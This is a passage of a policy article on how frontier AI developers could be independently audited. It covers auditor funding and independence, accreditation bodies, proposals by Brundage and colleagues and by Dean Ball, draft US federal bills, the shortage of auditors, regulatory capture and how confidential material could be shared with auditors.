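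An auditor's pay should never depend on the result, but Brundage and colleagues don't think this rule is enough, because an auditor may still hope to be hired again. They list other possible sources of payment, including insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry. If each of the accord's six signatories paid $2 million a year into a fund that an independent body used to assign and pay auditors, a developer that disliked a report could complain but couldn't replace the auditor.

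Under a scheme like AIUC's, insurers would have a reason to want accurate audits. But there is little evidence on how well any of these arrangements work, and Brundage and colleagues don't choose between them. At AAL-3 and above, they would forbid a developer from paying its own auditor. They wanted to see progress by the end of 2026, which is also the signatories' deadline for hiring auditors.

### Auditing the auditors

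Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of listed companies. It would set standards, subject to final government approval, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. They suggest that one way to inspect an audit is to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access. This would cost much more than reading the first auditor's files, but it could reveal mistakes that don't show up in them, even when they are in good order.

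Accreditation would have a basic tier and specialist qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. Until Congress creates an accrediting body, Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of auditors. These could measure, for example, whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

Two years earlier, the federal government had considered certifying AI auditors. In its March 2024 report, NTIA adopted the AICPA's recommendation that auditors should have professional licences, ethical standards and independent quality control. But it also warned that strict credentials could reduce the number of evaluators, and suggested that openness about an auditor's methods might be the most important check on quality. It didn't propose a particular body to certify auditors.

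NTIA also cited a proposal from ForHumanity, a non-profit that provides AI audit services, to make auditors liable for "false assurance of compliance". Brundage and colleagues worry more that lawsuits could deter auditors. A small evaluator might refuse to examine the riskiest developer if that developer could sue it over an honest but damaging report. They therefore suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, as long as injured people still have someone to sue.

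### Ball's licensed private auditors

Dean Ball, one of the 48 authors, made a separate proposal in *What Should Be Done*, published in Hyperdimensional in June 2026. Ball had worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan in the White House and was about to join OpenAI, but wrote that the proposal was his own. He also disclosed an affiliation with Fathom, an organisation that calls such auditors "independent verification organisations".

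Ball wants the government to license private auditors. A federal agency or a council of officials would review their applications. The auditors would check whether each developer follows its own published safety plan and examine how it manages the use of AI to build more capable AI. Different auditors could specialise, for instance in cyber or biological risks.

He gives three reasons for having private bodies do the audits instead of the government. Private bodies can pay experts more and buy computing power faster. They are also more likely to invent new kinds of audit, such as continuous checks by AI. Finally, foreign governments may trust a private body more than an American agency, which could spare developers some duplicate regulation abroad.

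Congress could require developers to be certified, or reward those that are with government contracts or protection from some lawsuits. Ball expects that insurers and large corporate customers would avoid uncertified developers anyway.

As with the Illinois audits, a developer could pass by promising little. In a letter to the Senate that ARI (2026) published in September, a coalition of advocates insisted that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards, and also wanted mandatory, independent audits.

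Ball accepts that the objection is legitimate but replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading developers are currently best placed to write a good one, and that time is short. He also expects auditors who work inside several companies to learn which practices are best, which could eventually lead to common standards. These are good reasons to begin with the developers' plans, but they don't explain why a vague plan should earn a certificate. An auditor could at least be required to report which of its clients' plans were weakest.

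Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, had proposed a voluntary version. Developers that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a discussion of that plan, the government could revoke a private certifier's licence for negligence, and every developer it had certified would then lose this protection. This gives developers a reason to choose a careful certifier. But it could also make officials reluctant to revoke a licence, since doing so would expose several companies to lawsuits, including some that had done nothing wrong.

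Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic has privately shown Congress and that also relies on outside evaluators. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of one of the catastrophes named in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. This rule is useful because the developer couldn't keep the worst findings to itself. Registration would do less to ensure quality unless evaluators had to show that they were competent.

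### Government evaluators

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft SAFE AI Act would place federal employees inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

Three members of the House, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, released an outline of the bill on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs argued that "no industry gets to police itself" and that Americans' safety should never depend on a company's promise. Maloy, the bill's only Republican backer, said developers should be able to show that they had "done their homework" before their most powerful systems went into wide use.

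Two other federal bills rely on independent verification organisations, as Ball's proposal does. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes an earlier version sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican who hasn't formally joined the new one. None of the three bills is law, and none would override stronger state laws, so they wouldn't necessarily threaten the Illinois audits.

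The argument for using government evaluators depends partly on how few frontier developers there are. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, examined OpenAI's proposal for annual outside audits by federally certified assessors. Khan pointed out that governments turn to private assessors when officials have too many assessments to handle, as in the federal programme for checking cloud services. With only about five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself. That might be faster than creating a new profession. Government assessors also wouldn't depend on fees from the companies they assessed, and they would be closer to the classified information that some tests require.

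Khan accepts that the work could grow as companies release more versions of their models, and thinks a mix of public and private assessors is reasonable. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision because governments struggle to recruit specialists and keep up with the technology. They also don't want one institution to have too much power over AI.

The SAFE AI Act would also be slow to take effect. Most of its measures would start only 18 months after passage, according to Hashim and colleagues, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028, almost two years after the signatories' deadline for hiring auditors.

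### The shortage of auditors

All these proposals require people who can evaluate frontier models and are willing to do it professionally. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety. They put METR's staff at roughly 21 to 50 and Apollo Research's at 15 to 20. The software company Databricks argued, in a comment quoted in NTIA's 2024 report, that the field was too immature for mandatory outside audits.

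In SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, founder Paul Roetzer guesses that the United States has at most about 500 top AI researchers. He asks who would audit the leading developers instead of working for them, given how much the developers pay.

Some of the work in an audit doesn't require top researchers. Accountants could do compliance checks like those that Illinois requires. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor bring in specialists for the harder parts and take responsibility for the whole audit. They also propose training academics, including graduate students, many of whom have the technical skills and could use the income.

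If an AAL-2 audit took ten people six months, auditing all six signatories at once would take 60 people. Doing so would occupy a large part of the present field, but it isn't impossible. Brundage and colleagues think the field could probably audit widely at the lower levels, but not audit every developer at the highest levels.

Government testing would also face the shortage of experts. Khan expects a federal evaluator to have more trouble paying for them than for computing power, even with the roughly $100 million a year that one draft House bill implied. But a government team that replaced several competing firms could need fewer people overall.

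The shortage also creates pressure to loosen the rules on independence, as in the Brundage proposal's compromise on shares. NTIA called this a dilemma because lower standards might produce more auditors but make their audits less effective.

### The case against setting rules early

Accreditation takes money and time, so early rules could favour large firms that already know how to get accredited. Khan makes a similar point about developers, comparing mandatory audits to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the leading companies. Brundage and colleagues would reduce the problem for auditors by letting unaccredited specialists work under an accredited lead. This would keep small groups of skilled testers in the field, though they would depend on the larger firms for work.

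Early rules could also preserve bad tests. If a regulation requires a model to pass a test of 200 particular questions, developers will make sure it passes, and the score will gradually stop showing whether the model is safe. Ball warned in June that a government safety standard written the next day might be irrelevant by September.

Brundage and colleagues reply that the rules should set the aims of an audit and let the methods change. A rule could require auditors to attack a model's safeguards with the strongest methods then available, without naming any. An audit's conclusions should also lapse when the developer makes a major change to the system. But flexible rules make it easier for a developer to find a lenient auditor and for an auditor to skip necessary checks, so they require an inspector who can recognise weak work.

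Waiting also has risks. Brundage and colleagues expect early practices on access and disclosure to influence what later laws can realistically demand. If the first contracts under the accord give auditors little access, developers may treat that as normal. Khan worries that if Congress cancelled state laws before the federal assessors and tests existed, there could be years with no working system.

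### Who might capture the licensing body

A body that licenses auditors could come to serve the companies it is meant to supervise, perhaps without anyone intending it. It would need staff who understood frontier models, and most such people have worked for the developers. It would probably also develop its tests with the developers' help and data. Khan argues that whoever defines the measurements decides what counts as dangerous, even if the law is neutral.

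Khan proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body. Staff would also need waiting periods and rules about which companies they could judge. Brundage and colleagues would add board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several sources of funding. Developers would still know more, but these measures would make it easier for outsiders to notice if a test had become suspiciously easy.

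Politicians could also capture the body. CAISI staff's informal reporting to a White House office is one reason to take this risk seriously. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members. The US government seems unlikely to agree to this for a body that decides who may audit American companies.

Ball's 2025 plan limits the danger differently, by letting the government license and investigate private bodies without giving it broad power to write rules. Officials would have fewer ways to interfere, though threatening to withdraw a licence would still be a powerful one. A supervisor that couldn't write rules would also struggle if all the licensed auditors became lax at the same time.

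### Sharing secret material

Developers have good reason to be careful about which auditors they let in. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen. An auditor with several clients could also carry one developer's ideas to another, even by accident.

Companies considering a merger face a similar problem, so they let a small team study the other side's confidential records and keep that team away from decisions where the information would be useful. AI auditors could work the same way, at the developer's offices and on computers the developer monitors. Different auditors could examine different parts of the company so that none saw everything.

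Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its model to answer them. Software can let an auditor test a model without seeing its files or revealing the questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use. For the largest models, auditors would still have to rely mainly on guarded rooms and contracts.

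Government evaluators could have security clearances, which should make some developers more comfortable. But Khan notes that there are no usable arrangements yet for sharing classified knowledge with evaluators.

Whoever supervises the auditor would need access too. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would give the supervisor the unredacted report and let it inspect the audit itself. More people would then see the material, although they could read it at the developer's offices, as the auditor did.
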